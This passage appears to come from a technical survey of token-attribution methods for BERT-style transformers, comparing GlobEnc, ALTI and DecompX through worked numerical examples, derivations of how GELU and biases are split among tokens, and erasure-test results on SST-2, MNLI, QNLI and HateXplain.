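The subscript $F$ stands for the Frobenius norm, the length of a matrix treated as one long list of numbers. Each pair of positions has a 768 × 768 table of derivatives, so the calculation is slow. On a single consumer graphics card, the maps for 256 SST-2 sentences took about two hours, while all the attention-based and length-based methods together took five seconds.

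The comparison is with this layer-by-layer method. Gradient times input, the reference score that GlobEnc is meant to match in the main experiment, needs only one backward pass per sentence. Someone who wants one score per word for the final prediction could therefore use it directly. GlobEnc's practical advantage is that it provides a full map for every layer with little computation.

GlobEnc has been put to other uses, partly because it takes little compute. *FrugalPrompt* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) used it on a BERT model with 110 million parameters to decide which words to delete from prompts for much larger models. With half the tokens removed, Llama-3 8B classified texts with an accuracy of 0.921, compared with 0.949 for full prompts. DecompX, a later method that includes the feed-forward network, gave 0.868. On reasoning problems, DecompX did better than GlobEnc, with a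 score of 0.265 against 0.146, but both were far below the 0.786 for full prompts.

These results don't test faithfulness, because the shortened prompt goes to a different model from the one GlobEnc explains. Raiyan and colleagues also derive a limit on how much deletion can hurt, assuming that the harm from deleting a token is at most a constant times its score. GlobEnc's experiments offer little support for this assumption, since they compare the order of the scores with gradients and don't involve deleting words.

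### Outlier weights in the two normalisations

The drop from 0.73 to −0.21 needs an explanation, because the first normalisation is a real part of the model and its split is exact. Rollout does not cause the drop, since Modarressi and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared single-layer maps with the layer-by-layer derivatives. The map that covered the layer only up to the first normalisation again matched the derivatives much less closely than the other maps did.

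GlobEnc looks for the cause in the learned scales, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. Each has 768 values, a few of which are far from the rest. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found two dimensions in BERT-base, 308 and 381, whose scale and shift in the second normalisation were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half the layers. In layer 11, the second normalisation's scale averages 0.817, but it is 1.671 in dimension 308 and 0.185 in dimension 381. Both dimensions also have outlying scales in the first normalisation.

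Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, found a similar case in dimension 557 of the BERT-base model they studied. Its scale in the first normalisation is among the six largest in each of the first ten layers. Kovaleva and colleagues found the outliers in different dimensions in different releases of BERT-base, so the architecture doesn't determine their position.

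Using the same three-standard-deviation rule for the scales, Modarressi and colleagues found strong negative correlations between the outlier weights of the two normalisations, so one tends to shrink the dimensions that the other enlarges. A map that stops between the two would therefore be based on sizes that some dimensions don't keep until the end of the layer.

A made-up example shows how one dimension can reverse a ranking. Suppose the contribution of "meaningful" has length 3 across the ordinary dimensions and a value of 0.2 in an outlier dimension. The full stop's contribution has length 1 across the ordinary dimensions and a value of 1 in the outlier. The first normalisation multiplies the outlier by 5, the second multiplies it by 0.2, and all other scales equal 1. We can ignore the standard deviations, because they divide both contributions equally, and the means, because one dimension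 in 768 hardly affects them.

| Point in the layer | Length for "meaningful" | Length for the full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Before either normalisation | 3.01 | 1.41 |
| After the first | 3.16 | 5.10 |
| After both | 3.01 | 1.41 |

Halfway through the layer, the full stop appears to contribute more than "meaningful", but the second normalisation restores the original order. This would also explain why leaving out both normalisations works almost as well as including both.

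Modarressi and colleagues present the cancellation as speculation, and their evidence is indirect. A direct test would replace the outlying values of $\gamma_1$ with average ones in the attribution, but not in the model, and check whether the correlation recovers. The cancellation wouldn't show that these dimensions are unimportant to BERT. When Kovaleva and colleagues set the scale and shift of both outlier dimensions to zero in the second normalisation of every layer, changing only 48 numbers, accuracy on SST-2 fell by 20.8 percentage points from 92.5 per cent. Disabling random pairs of other dimensions had practically no effect.

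The second normalisation also counteracts the feed-forward network. Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) found that, in the layers where this network changes the map most, $\gamma_2$ tends to be small in the dimensions where the network's output is large, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.78 in BERT models. This may reduce the effect of GlobEnc's main omission, because the normalisation suppresses part of what the feed-forward network would have added to the map.

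Kobayashi and colleagues measured the mixing ratio at the end of the attention block, where the first normalisation had lowered it a little. The two normalisations have opposing effects, so the ratio could be different at the end of the layer if the second undoes some of the first's rescaling.

### ALTI works without the second normalisation

ALTI also stops after the first normalisation, yet it did well in erasure tests. Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the second normalisation barely changed its results. This suggests that including one normalisation without the other does not always ruin a map.

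The likely reason is that ALTI's L1 distance is less sensitive to outlier dimensions. Neither research team tested this explanation, but the example above supports it. If the ordinary part of each contribution is spread evenly over 767 dimensions, the L1 lengths after the first normalisation are 84.1 for "meaningful" and 32.7 for the full stop, compared with 83.3 and 28.7 after both normalisations. The outlier that reversed the order of the L2 lengths has little effect on the L1 lengths.

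However, L1 distance can't be the whole explanation. In Ferrando and colleagues' erasure test on BERT, ALTI with L2 distance did almost as well as with L1 and far better than plain length, although all three scores stop after the first normalisation. Comparing each contribution with the block's output therefore seems to protect somewhat against outliers, even when the distance squares them. The choice of test may also matter, because GlobEnc agrees with gradients but does poorly in erasure tests. An experiment would separate these possibilities if it computed length, L2 distance and L1 distance, each with and without the second normalisation, and scored all six versions on both gradients and erasure.

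## Splitting the feed-forward network's output despite its nonlinearity

GlobEnc and ALTI both leave out the feed-forward network. Mickus and colleagues call its output the only term that prevents linear algebra from completely splitting a transformer's vectors, because the network contains a nonlinear activation function. Two papers from 2023 split the output anyway, one by replacing the activation function with a straight line and the other by using integrated gradients, and both rules are the same formula.

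### How a network that sees one position can reweight tokens

The feed-forward network in BERT-base has 3,072 hidden neurons. Each neuron computes a pre-activation $s$, which is a weighted sum of the elements of $z_i$ plus a bias. It then applies the activation function $g$ to $s$ and multiplies its own output vector by the result. The network's output $t_i$ is the sum of these scaled vectors plus a final bias.

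BERT's activation function is GELU, which *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) defines as

$$g(s)=s\,\Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi(s)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $s$. GELU returns almost exactly $s$ when $s$ is large and positive, and almost zero when $s$ is large and negative.

Suppose the vector at "film" is $(3,1)$, of which $(3,0)$ came from "film" itself and $(0,1)$ from "deep". A neuron that takes the first element and has a bias of −5 has a pre-activation of −2 and outputs −0.05, so it adds almost nothing. A neuron that takes the second element and has no bias outputs 0.84, and if its output vector is $(0,5)$, it adds $(0,\,4.2)$. The network's output then comes almost entirely from "deep", although the vector from "film" was three times as long.

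A linear network could also stretch one direction more than another, but by the same factor in every text. The activation function makes the factor depend on the input. If the first element had been 8 instead of 3, the neuron with the bias of −5 would have output 3.00, and "film" would have passed through too.

### Why the activation function blocks a simple split

The weights before the activation function cause no difficulty. Multiplying by $W_1$ is linear, so each token's contribution to the pre-activations is

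$$s_{i\leftarrow j}=z_{i\leftarrow j}W_1$$

For a single neuron, these contributions are ordinary numbers $s_j$ that add up to $s$, apart from the bias. The problem comes at the next step, because applying $g$ to each contribution separately gives the wrong total:

$$g\Big(\sum_j s_j\Big)\neq\sum_j g(s_j)$$

If two tokens contribute +3 and −1 to a neuron's input, the neuron outputs $g(2)=1.95$, but applying $g$ to each contribution separately gives a total of $g(3)+g(-1)=2.84$. If they contribute +3 and −4, the neuron outputs −0.16, but the separate results add up to 3.00. The error is largest when one token suppresses a neuron that another would have activated.

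In *Why bother with geometry?*, Mickus and Vázquez (2023) list how researchers had dealt with the feed-forward network's nonlinearity. Some left the network unanalysed, as GlobEnc does. Others approximated the activation function with a straight line near the observed input, or studied only networks whose activation functions have convenient mathematical properties.

### One slope for every token

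Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, use a straight line, but not the usual tangent. Theirs runs from the origin through the point $(s,\,g(s))$, so its slope is $g(s)/s$. They multiply every token's contribution to the neuron by this slope:

$$s_j\;\longmapsto\;\frac{g(s)}{s}\,s_j$$

The results add up to $g(s)$, because the $s_j$ add up to $s$. Applying the rule to all neurons and then multiplying by $W_2$ gives each token's part of the network's output. The slope is computed from the complete pre-activation and is frozen, like the standard deviation in layer normalisation.

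For GELU, the slope is $\Phi(s)$, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The division is undefined at $s=0$, but the slope tends to 0.5 there. The activation step can therefore shrink a token's contribution to a neuron but never enlarge it or reverse its sign. Any amplification must come from the weights on either side, as it did with the output vector $(0,5)$. The slope can also be read as a probability, based on the 2016 paper's motivation for GELU. A neuron that passed on its input with probability $\Phi(s)$ and otherwise output zero would output $s\,\Phi(s)$ on average.

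For +3 and −1, the slope is $\Phi(2)=0.977$, and the contributions become 2.93 and −0.98. For +3 and −4, the slope is $\Phi(-1)=0.159$, and the contributions become 0.48 and −0.63. In each case, the two contributions add up to the neuron's output.

Modarressi and colleagues assume that the activation function passes through the origin and never decreases. GELU meets the first condition but decreases for inputs below about −0.75. They disregard this because GELU's values are small there. Those values never fall below −0.17, but the tokens' shares of them can be large. Contributions of +30 and −31 also give $s=-1$, and the rule turns them into 4.76 and −4.92, although the neuron's output is only −0.16.

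### Integrated gradients give the same slope

Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) apply integrated gradients to the activation function alone. They treat a neuron's output as a function of the separate contributions, $g(s_1+\dots+s_n)$, and use zero as the baseline for each. Since $g$ depends only on the sum, its derivative is the same for every token. Token $j$ therefore gets

$$\mathrm{IG}_j=s_j\int_0^1 g'(\lambda s)\,d\lambda$$

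Substituting $r=\lambda s$ solves the integral:

$$\int_0^1 g'(\lambda s)\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{s}\int_0^s g'(r)\,dr=\frac{g(s)-g(0)}{s}$$

When $g(0)=0$, the integrated gradients multiplier is $g(s)/s$, the slope in DecompX. GELU meets this condition, as does ReLU, which returns $s$ when it is positive and zero otherwise. The logistic function does not, since its $g(0)$ is $0.5$. For that function, integrated gradients would share out $g(s)-0.5$, while the slope rule would share out all of $g(s)$.

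Kobayashi and colleagues describe DecompX's treatment as a "coarse linear approximation" and their own as free of approximation. The derivation shows that the two treatments do not differ in this way at the activation step. It also shows that Kobayashi and colleagues do not need numerical integration, because one division per neuron gives the same result.

A similar equivalence was already known for DeepLIFT, which *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced. DeepLIFT compares the input with a reference input, and its "Rescale" rule divides the change in a neuron's output among the neuron's inputs in proportion to their changes. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that this rule, applied to one layer, matches integrated gradients. With a reference of zero, the Rescale rule becomes the slope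 rule. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that DeepLIFT can run as ordinary backpropagation if another function replaces the gradient at each nonlinearity.

### The bias before the activation function

The two papers still divide the output differently because of the bias. A neuron's pre-activation includes its own bias and whatever reaches it from the biases of the attention block. Kobayashi and colleagues treat all this as one more contribution, apply the same slope to it as to the tokens, and put its share into a separate bias term.

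DecompX either drops the biases or spreads them over the tokens. To spread a bias vector $b$, it gives each token a weight that depends on how strongly the bias aligns with the token's contribution vector $q_j$:

$$\omega_j=\frac{\lvert b\cdot q_j\rvert}{\sum_k\lvert b\cdot q_k\rvert}$$

Suppose two tokens contribute +3 and −1 to a neuron and the bias contributes −0.5. The pre-activation is 1.5, the slope is 0.933 and the output is 1.40. Kobayashi and colleagues' version gives the tokens 2.80 and −0.93 and the bias −0.47. If DecompX divides the bias between the tokens with weights ¾ and ¼, their contributions become 2.625 and −1.125 before the activation function, and 2.45 and −1.05 after it. The contributions sum to the output in both versions, but only DecompX assigns the whole output to tokens. That requires a rule for dividing the bias, and Modarressi and colleagues justify theirs by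 intuition and preliminary results.

### What a shared slope hides

Mickus and Vázquez warn that a slope taken from the complete vector obscures attribution to single tokens, because it already depends on all of them. Their warning is about the tangent, but it applies equally to $g(s)/s$. Any interaction between the tokens goes into one number, which is the same for every token.

The rule can hide how strongly a token suppressed a neuron. In the case of +3 and −4, the neuron would output 3.00 without the −4 and outputs −0.16 with it. The suppressing token lowered the output by 3.15, but the rule gives it only −0.63. With ReLU, the slope here is zero, so a token that switched off a strongly active neuron gets a score of zero, the same as a token that had no effect on it.

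A shared slope can also give a token too much credit. Suppose "meaningful" contributes +4 to a neuron's input and the rest of the sentence contributes −2. Adding "meaningful" raises the neuron's output from −0.05 to 1.95, a change of 2.00, but the slope rule assigns 3.91 to "meaningful" and −1.95 to the rest. The rule credits all of the +4 at the same rate, even though half of it only cancelled the −2 and the other half activated the neuron.

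Integrated gradients raises all contributions from zero together, in fixed proportion, so their sum goes from 0 to 2 and is never negative. This path doesn't include the step in which "meaningful" takes the neuron from inactive to active, so the method can't isolate that step's effect.

Other rules divide the same output differently. DeepLIFT's "RevealCancel" rule separates positive from negative contributions. As *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains it, the positive part gets its average effect before and after the negative part joins. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, use the tangent. They multiply each contribution by $g'(s)$ and put the remainder, $g(s)-g'(s)\,s$, in the bias term. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, hold the neuron's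 output fixed and share it out by a softmax over the contributions. For the two cases, with GELU and no bias, the rules give:

| Rule | Contributions of +3 and −1 | Contributions of +3 and −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared slope $g(s)/s$ | 2.93 and −0.98 | 0.48 and −0.63 |
| RevealCancel | 2.55 and −0.60 | 1.42 and −1.58 |
| Tangent | 3.26 and −1.09, remainder −0.22 | −0.25 and 0.33, remainder −0.24 |
| Softmax | 1.92 and 0.04 | −0.16 and 0.00 |

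Every row adds up to the neuron's output, so completeness gives no reason to prefer one over another. RevealCancel gives much more weight to the suppression in the right-hand column. The tangent reverses both signs in that column because GELU is decreasing at −1. With ReLU, the tangent and the shared slope agree wherever the pre-activation isn't zero.

When there is one positive and one negative contribution, as in both cases here, RevealCancel gives the same result as the Shapley value from game theory, which averages a participant's effect over every order in which the participants could join. Kobayashi and colleagues compared Shapley values with integrated gradients on BERT-tiny, using ten sentences of at most 15 tokens. The two methods gave similar average changes to the map for each component. This is some evidence that the averages are reliable in a two-layer model, but it doesn't show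 how often single tokens get misleading scores. A larger comparison would be slow because the exact Shapley calculation has to consider every subset of the tokens. Even the sampling versions took more than 15 minutes for a 15-token input, compared with less than a second for integrated gradients.

Hong and colleagues tested the choice of rule more directly. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by" and masked the tokens that each version of their method ranked highest. Masking the top 10 per cent changed the probability of the right answer by 80.8 per cent with the softmax and by 59.4 per cent with a proportional split, which, judging by its description, is the slope rule. Keeping only the top half of the tokens, where a smaller change is better, changed the probability by 81.6 per cent with the softmax and by 92.3 per cent with the proportional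 split.

This is the best evidence that the shared slope misses something, though it comes from one model and one dataset. Llama 2 also has a gated feed-forward network, which multiplies two signals together, so the result may not carry over to BERT. The softmax, which Hong and colleagues call heuristic, also has defects. It can't show that a token opposed the output, so the token that contributed −1 gets a small positive share of a positive output. Its scores also don't add up when tokens are merged. In one example, the pieces "Catal" and "onia" score 6.16 and 1.27 separately but 6.38 as a single unit. The slope rule would always give a word the sum of its pieces' scores.

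### How much the network changes a layer's map

With the activation function dealt with, the rest of the layer follows the same pattern as the attention block. If $t_{i\leftarrow j}$ is token $j$'s part of the network's output, then

$$v_{i\leftarrow j}=t_{i\leftarrow j}+z_{i\leftarrow j}$$

The second normalisation then splits as it does in GlobEnc. The residual term $z_{i\leftarrow j}$ belongs in the sum for every $j$. The appendix of Kobayashi and colleagues' paper prints it only for $j=i$, but omitting the other terms would discard the context that $z_i$ already carries and break completeness.

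Kobayashi and colleagues used the split to measure how much each component changes a layer's map. They studied eleven masked models (BERTs of six sizes, three more BERT-base models trained from different random seeds, and two RoBERTas) and two causal models, GPT-2 and OPT, which predict the next word from the preceding ones. The texts were the 992 Wikipedia passages and 872 SST-2 sentences from their earlier work. For each text, they mapped the lengths of all contribution vectors before and after a component, and scored the change as one minus the rank correlation between the two maps. A score of 0 means that the component did not change the ranking of the position pairs.

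Averaged over layers on the Wikipedia texts, the feed-forward network scored 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, while layer normalisation scored 0.27 and 0.38 respectively. In BERT-base, the network had its largest effects in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11, and normalisation had its largest in layers 10 and 11. In GPT-2, the network had its largest effects in the early layers. Likewise, in the other models tested, the network had larger effects in the middle and late layers of masked models and in the early layers of causal ones. Kobayashi and colleagues leave the cause of this difference open.

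To find the pairs of tokens whose connection the network strengthened most, they scaled each column of the maps to sum to one, then subtracted the map before the network from the map after it. Many of the top pairs belong to the same word or expression. In BERT's first layer, the network strengthened the contribution of "soap" to "opera" and of "art" to "deco". The top pairs also included "marshall" and "islands" in BERT's second layer, and "rather" and "than" in GPT-2's third. In BERT's eleventh layer, however, most of the top pairs were two occurrences of the same word, such as "highway" and "highway".

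Frequent co-occurrence doesn't explain the pattern, since the correlation between how much a pair was strengthened in BERT and how strongly its words are associated in Wikipedia was only 0.06 to 0.14. But the classification covers only the top 50 pairs per layer, and one of the researchers labelled them by hand, using categories chosen after a first look at such pairs. Some pairs, such as "no" and "situation" from BERT's ninth layer, fit no obvious category. The classification is good evidence that the network strengthens some links within words and phrases, but weaker evidence that this is its main effect on the mixture.

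### The surrounding components weaken the effect

Most of the feed-forward network's change to the map disappears by the end of the layer. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the map before the network differed much less from the map after the subsequent residual connection and normalisation than from the map directly after the network. For GPT-2, they used the first normalisation of the next layer.

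The residual connection does part of this by adding $z_i$ back. In most layers, $z_i$ is more than twice as long as the network's output, so the old mixture of tokens dominates the sum. The imbalance is smaller in layers 10 and 11 of BERT and in the early layers of GPT-2, where the network also changes the map a lot.

Normalisation cancels much of the remaining effect, because its learned scale tends to be small in the few dimensions where the network's output is largest. Leaving out the 1 per cent of dimensions with the smallest scales, about eight of 768, cut the network's average effect by more than half in BERT, to 0.09, and almost entirely in GPT-2, to 0.02. Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that these dimensions flag a possible change in the mixture, which normalisation then usually erases, and they see this as a sign of redundancy in the layer.

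Part of this finding may come from the maps' use of the L2 norm, which a few large dimensions can dominate, as they did in GlobEnc when it stopped after the first normalisation. The network's large initial effect could reflect those few dimensions more than a general reweighting of tokens. Repeating the measurement with the L1 norm would help to separate the two. Even if the net change in the map is small, the network may still matter to the prediction, because it can change the vectors' directions without changing which are longest.

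### Including the network improves erasure scores

Modarressi and colleagues tested whether the network's contribution matters for finding the tokens behind a prediction. They fine-tuned BERT-base on four tasks, masked the highest-ranked tokens and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability over several masking rates. The fourth task, QNLI, asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They added the network to GlobEnc, and they removed it from DecompX, which carries contribution vectors through all layers to the classifier instead of multiplying maps. These are the AOPC scores, where higher is better:

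| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with the network | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| DecompX without the network | 0.494 | 0.601 | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

The gain for GlobEnc is consistent but small, at most 0.035, while DecompX gains 0.133 on SST-2 and 0.102 on MNLI. One likely reason is that GlobEnc reduces every vector to its length at the end of each layer. This discards the feed-forward network's effect on the vectors' directions, and the surrounding components have already undone much of its effect on the ranking of their lengths. DecompX keeps the directions, and the classifier's output depends on them.

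QNLI is an exception. Including the feed-forward network leaves DecompX's AOPC practically unchanged, and the model's accuracy after masking is slightly lower when DecompX omits the network (55.97 against 57.50 per cent), which favours leaving it out.

The ablation compares the slope rule only with ignoring the network, so it can't show that the rule divides the network's output well. The feed-forward outputs are a large part of BERT's vectors, and even a crude division might be better than none. Modarressi and colleagues acknowledge that giving each token its own slope might capture more of the activation function's behaviour, but preferred a simple rule that keeps the sum exact. Testing that choice in BERT would require replacing the slope rule with RevealCancel or the softmax and leaving the rest of DecompX unchanged.

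## Carrying contribution vectors through every layer to the prediction

Suppose "deep" contributes the vector $(2,0)$ to the position of "film" and $(-2,0)$ to the position of the full stop, and the other words together contribute $(0,2)$ to each. The two positions then hold $(2,2)$ and $(-2,2)$. In the next layer, [CLS] averages these vectors to get $(0,2)$. The parts that came from "deep" cancel, so its true contribution to [CLS] is zero.

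Rollout does not capture this. Measured by length, half of each position's vector comes from "deep", and half of the [CLS] vector comes from each position, so the score for "deep" is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Using signed local scores also gives 0.5, because at both positions the contribution from "deep" points partly along the vector it helped to form, which makes its projection positive.

Now suppose a second attention head attends to the full stop and reverses the sign of what it collects. [CLS] then receives half of $(2,2)$ minus half of $(-2,2)$, which is $(2,0)$, and all of it comes from "deep". The local scores and the rollout score of 0.5 are the same as before. Since the correct share for "deep" was zero before and is now 100%, no rule that uses only these local scores can be right in both cases.

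DecompX, which Modarressi and colleagues published a year after GlobEnc, carries each token's contribution as a vector through every layer and then through the classifier. It produces single numbers only at the end.

### One vector for every position and source

The method starts from the embeddings, where each position contains only its own token:

$$x^{0}_{i\leftarrow k}=\begin{cases}x_i^{0} & k=i\\ 0 & k\neq i\end{cases}$$

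Each layer takes in $n\times n$ vectors $x^{\ell-1}_{j\leftarrow k}$, one for every position $j$ and original token $k$, and returns $n\times n$ new ones. The film review has 64 such vectors, each with 768 numbers. An ordinary forward pass supplies the frozen quantities: the attention weights, the standard deviations and the slopes of the activation function.

Leaving out the biases for now, attention collects token $k$'s share from every position:

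$$a_{i\leftarrow k}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}^{h}\,x^{\ell-1}_{j\leftarrow k}\,W_V^{h}W_O^{h}$$

Opposite parts from different positions cancel in the sum over $j$, before anything measures their length.

The residual connection and the first normalisation follow:

$$u_{i\leftarrow k}=a_{i\leftarrow k}+x^{\ell-1}_{i\leftarrow k},\qquad z_{i\leftarrow k}=\frac{u_{i\leftarrow k}-m(u_{i\leftarrow k})}{s(u_i)}\odot\gamma_1$$

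When a single layer was split on its own, everything that came through the residual connection counted as the position's own. Here the residual connection passes on a separate share for every token. If layer 3 mixed part of "deep" into "film", that part still belongs to the share of "deep" in layer 4. Mohebbi and colleagues objected to the mixing ratio because the residual vector already contains context, and keeping separate shares removes that objection.

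The feed-forward network multiplies every token's share by the same slopes $\theta_i=g(s)/s$, one for each hidden neuron, and the second residual connection and normalisation complete the layer:

$$t_{i\leftarrow k}=\big(\theta_i\odot z_{i\leftarrow k}W_1\big)W_2,\qquad v_{i\leftarrow k}=t_{i\leftarrow k}+z_{i\leftarrow k}$$

$$x^{\ell}_{i\leftarrow k}=\frac{v_{i\leftarrow k}-m(v_{i\leftarrow k})}{s(v_i)}\odot\gamma_2$$

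These vectors are the input to the next layer. Their lengths give a global map at any depth, without rollout.

The sum is exact, but it depends on freezing many quantities. For BERT-base, these include 144 tables of attention weights and, at every position, 24 standard deviations and 36,864 slopes. As in a single layer, a token's share therefore describes its part in this one computation, not what BERT would do without the token.

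### From the [CLS] vector to a score for each class

After the last layer, only the $n$ vectors at [CLS] matter. They first go through a "pooler", which multiplies them by a 768 × 768 matrix and applies the function tanh. A second matrix then gives one number per class, the logit, which goes into the softmax. Since tanh passes through the origin and always increases, the slope rule applies to it as well:

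$$F_{c\leftarrow k}=\big(\theta^{P}\odot x^{L}_{[\mathrm{CLS}]\leftarrow k}W_P\big)\,w_c,\qquad F_c=\sum_{k=1}^{n}F_{c\leftarrow k}$$

Here $W_P$ is the pooler's matrix, $\theta^{P}$ contains its slopes and $w_c$ is the column of the second matrix for class $c$. The second equation holds once the method has also distributed the biases. The film review gets sixteen scores, one for each of its eight tokens in each of the two classes. A score is positive if the token's share raised the class's logit and negative if it lowered it.

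The softmax is applied after the contributions are summed, which affects how to read the scores. Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "positive" and −1.9 for "negative", which gives "positive" a probability of 0.98. If "meaningful" contributes 1.5 to the first logit and −1.4 to the second, it widens the gap between them by 2.9. If the full stop contributes 0.4 to both, it has a positive score for "positive" but no effect on the probability, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, it is therefore safer to decompose the difference between their logits. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* to explain why a model prefers one verb form to another.

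Class-specific scores can also show which words matter to which class. In one MNLI example, BERT correctly predicted that one sentence follows from another, and GlobEnc and ALTI both highlighted the words "or bolted". DecompX assigned those words a small contribution to that prediction but a larger one to the score for "contradiction". Modarressi and colleagues conclude that any explanation leaving out the classifier is incomplete. The example illustrates this clearly, but the only evidence that the words mattered to "contradiction" is DecompX's own map.

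### Sharing out the biases

If DecompX drops BERT's biases, the scores no longer add up to the logit. The alternative is to divide each bias vector $b$ among the tokens according to its absolute dot product with each token's share, the same rule already described for the feed-forward network. Modarressi and colleagues call this rule "AbsDot". The argument for it is that a bias most affects shares that are long and lie along its direction. If the rule used direction alone, padding, the filler that brings texts to equal length, could receive a large part of the bias despite having almost no vector of its own.

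The rule is hard to justify beyond that. For example, if $b=(1,0)$ and three tokens have shares $(3,0)$, $(-3,0)$ and $(1,5)$, the weights are 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, so the second token gets as much of the bias as the first even though it points directly against it. If the first two tokens are pieces of one word and their shares are added before the rule is applied, the word's share is $(0,0)$, so it gets none of the bias and the third token gets all of it. The division therefore depends on how the vocabulary splits words.

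DecompX applies this rule five times in every layer: once for attention, twice in the feed-forward network and once in each normalisation. The classifier adds two more biases, so the rule is applied 62 times to produce a score. Biases account for a sizeable part of BERT's final vector, so the scores depend a good deal on how the rule divides them among the tokens.

Oh and Schuler's method for text-generating models avoids the choice by carrying one extra vector for the biases through the same layers. The tokens' scores add up to the logit minus this vector's contribution, so no token is credited with what came from the biases. But the scores then don't account for the whole prediction, so a reader also has to look at the bias term.

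The treatment of biases can change the sign of a score. In the same MNLI example, DecompX ranked the tokens in the same order with and without biases, but Modarressi and colleagues consider the zero point correct only in the version with biases. The zero point separates tokens that count for the label from tokens that count against it. Without biases, [SEP] also received a disproportionate weight. But if the zero point depends on AbsDot, so does the sign of any score close to it, and another complete rule could reverse that sign.

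### Results on four datasets

The erasure test that Modarressi and colleagues used to measure the effect of the feed-forward network also compared DecompX with ALTI and two gradient methods. They replaced tokens with [MASK] instead of deleting them, because BERT saw masked text in training. These are the AOPC scores for masking the highest-ranked tokens (higher is better):

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
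|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient times input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX beats the next best method on every dataset, by 0.072 to 0.211. The order of the other methods varies across datasets, with ALTI second on SST-2 and HateXplain and integrated gradients second on the two tasks with pairs of texts.

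The same method also did best when the lowest-ranked tokens were masked. Keeping only the top 10 per cent of tokens reduced its accuracy on SST-2 by 2.64 percentage points from 92.89 per cent, compared with 7.34 points for the next best vector-based method and 15.6 points for the best gradient method.

In a third test, they trained a new BERT model on only the top-ranked 20 per cent of tokens for single texts and 40 per cent for pairs. On SST-2, the new model scored 92.20 with the tokens selected by DecompX, 88.30 with ALTI's and 64.56 with those from integrated gradients. This test favours methods that score tokens for a particular class. If BERT classifies a mixed review as negative, DecompX selects the words that support "negative" and leaves out the praise, so the selection itself can reveal BERT's prediction to the new model.

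### How much of the lead comes from the sign

DecompX was the only method in this comparison with signed scores. GlobEnc and ALTI can't produce them. Gradient methods can, but Modarressi and colleagues reduced each token's gradient vector to its length, which removes the sign. Arras and colleagues keep the sign, with no extra effort, by computing gradient times input as a dot product.

Erasure tests favor signed rankings, which can score much better than unsigned ones even when both measure the size of every contribution perfectly. Suppose BERT calls a review positive, and "deep" adds 1.5 to the gap between the logits, "dull" subtracts 1.2 and the remaining words add 0.5. If the contributions simply add up, the gap is 0.8 and the probability of "positive" is 0.69. An unsigned ranking masks "deep" first and "dull" second, so the probability falls to 0.33 and then rises to 0.62. A signed ranking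 masks "deep" first, then the remaining words, and "dull" last, so the probability falls to 0.33 and then to 0.23 before "dull" is masked.

The results show signs of this effect. On SST-2, where guessing is right about half the time, accuracy averaged 40.80 per cent after masking DecompX's top tokens, compared with 57.65 per cent after masking ALTI's. An average below chance suggests that the remaining words often favoured the other class. Masking DecompX's lowest-ranked tokens also raised the predicted probability very slightly on average (an AOPC of −0.001), as would be expected if those tokens include words that count against the prediction.

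The ablations, in which the researchers removed one part of the method at a time, also suggest that the sign matters. These are again AOPC scores for masking the highest-ranked tokens:

| Version | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |
| Without biases | 0.635 | 0.705 | 0.437 | 0.615 |
| Without the classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |

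Removing the classifier lowers the score most on all four datasets, more than removing the feed-forward network does, and by over half on SST-2. But without the classifier there is no logit to divide among the tokens, so this version ranks them by the length of their vectors at [CLS]. This removes the classifier's weights, the choice of class and the sign together. Ranking tokens by the absolute value of DecompX's full scores would isolate the effect of the sign. Summing the elements of integrated gradients would make the comparison fairer.

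Leaving out the biases slightly improves the result on three datasets and worsens it on QNLI. This is weak evidence about AbsDot, because masking tokens in order of importance tests only their order, while the rule is mainly meant to set the zero point. The test also never masks the special tokens, so it can't show whether AbsDot corrects the weight of [SEP].

### Propagation compared with rollout

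DecompX without the classifier can be compared with rollout on nearly equal terms. GlobEnc with the feed-forward network added covers the same parts of each layer and also uses vector lengths, but it reduces the vectors to numbers after every layer, whereas this version of DecompX does so once, at the end. This version of DecompX scores higher on MNLI (0.591 against 0.533), QNLI (0.380 against 0.354) and HateXplain (0.435 against 0.406), but lower on SST-2 (0.288 against 0.326).

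Modarressi and colleagues describe the benefit of propagation as clear, but their figures support a modest one on three datasets and none on SST-2, where the complete method has its largest lead. ALTI, which uses rollout and ignores the feed-forward network, also beats the version without the classifier on SST-2 and HateXplain. Cancellation like that in the opening example is possible, but these experiments don't show how often it occurs in BERT or how much of rollout's error it explains.

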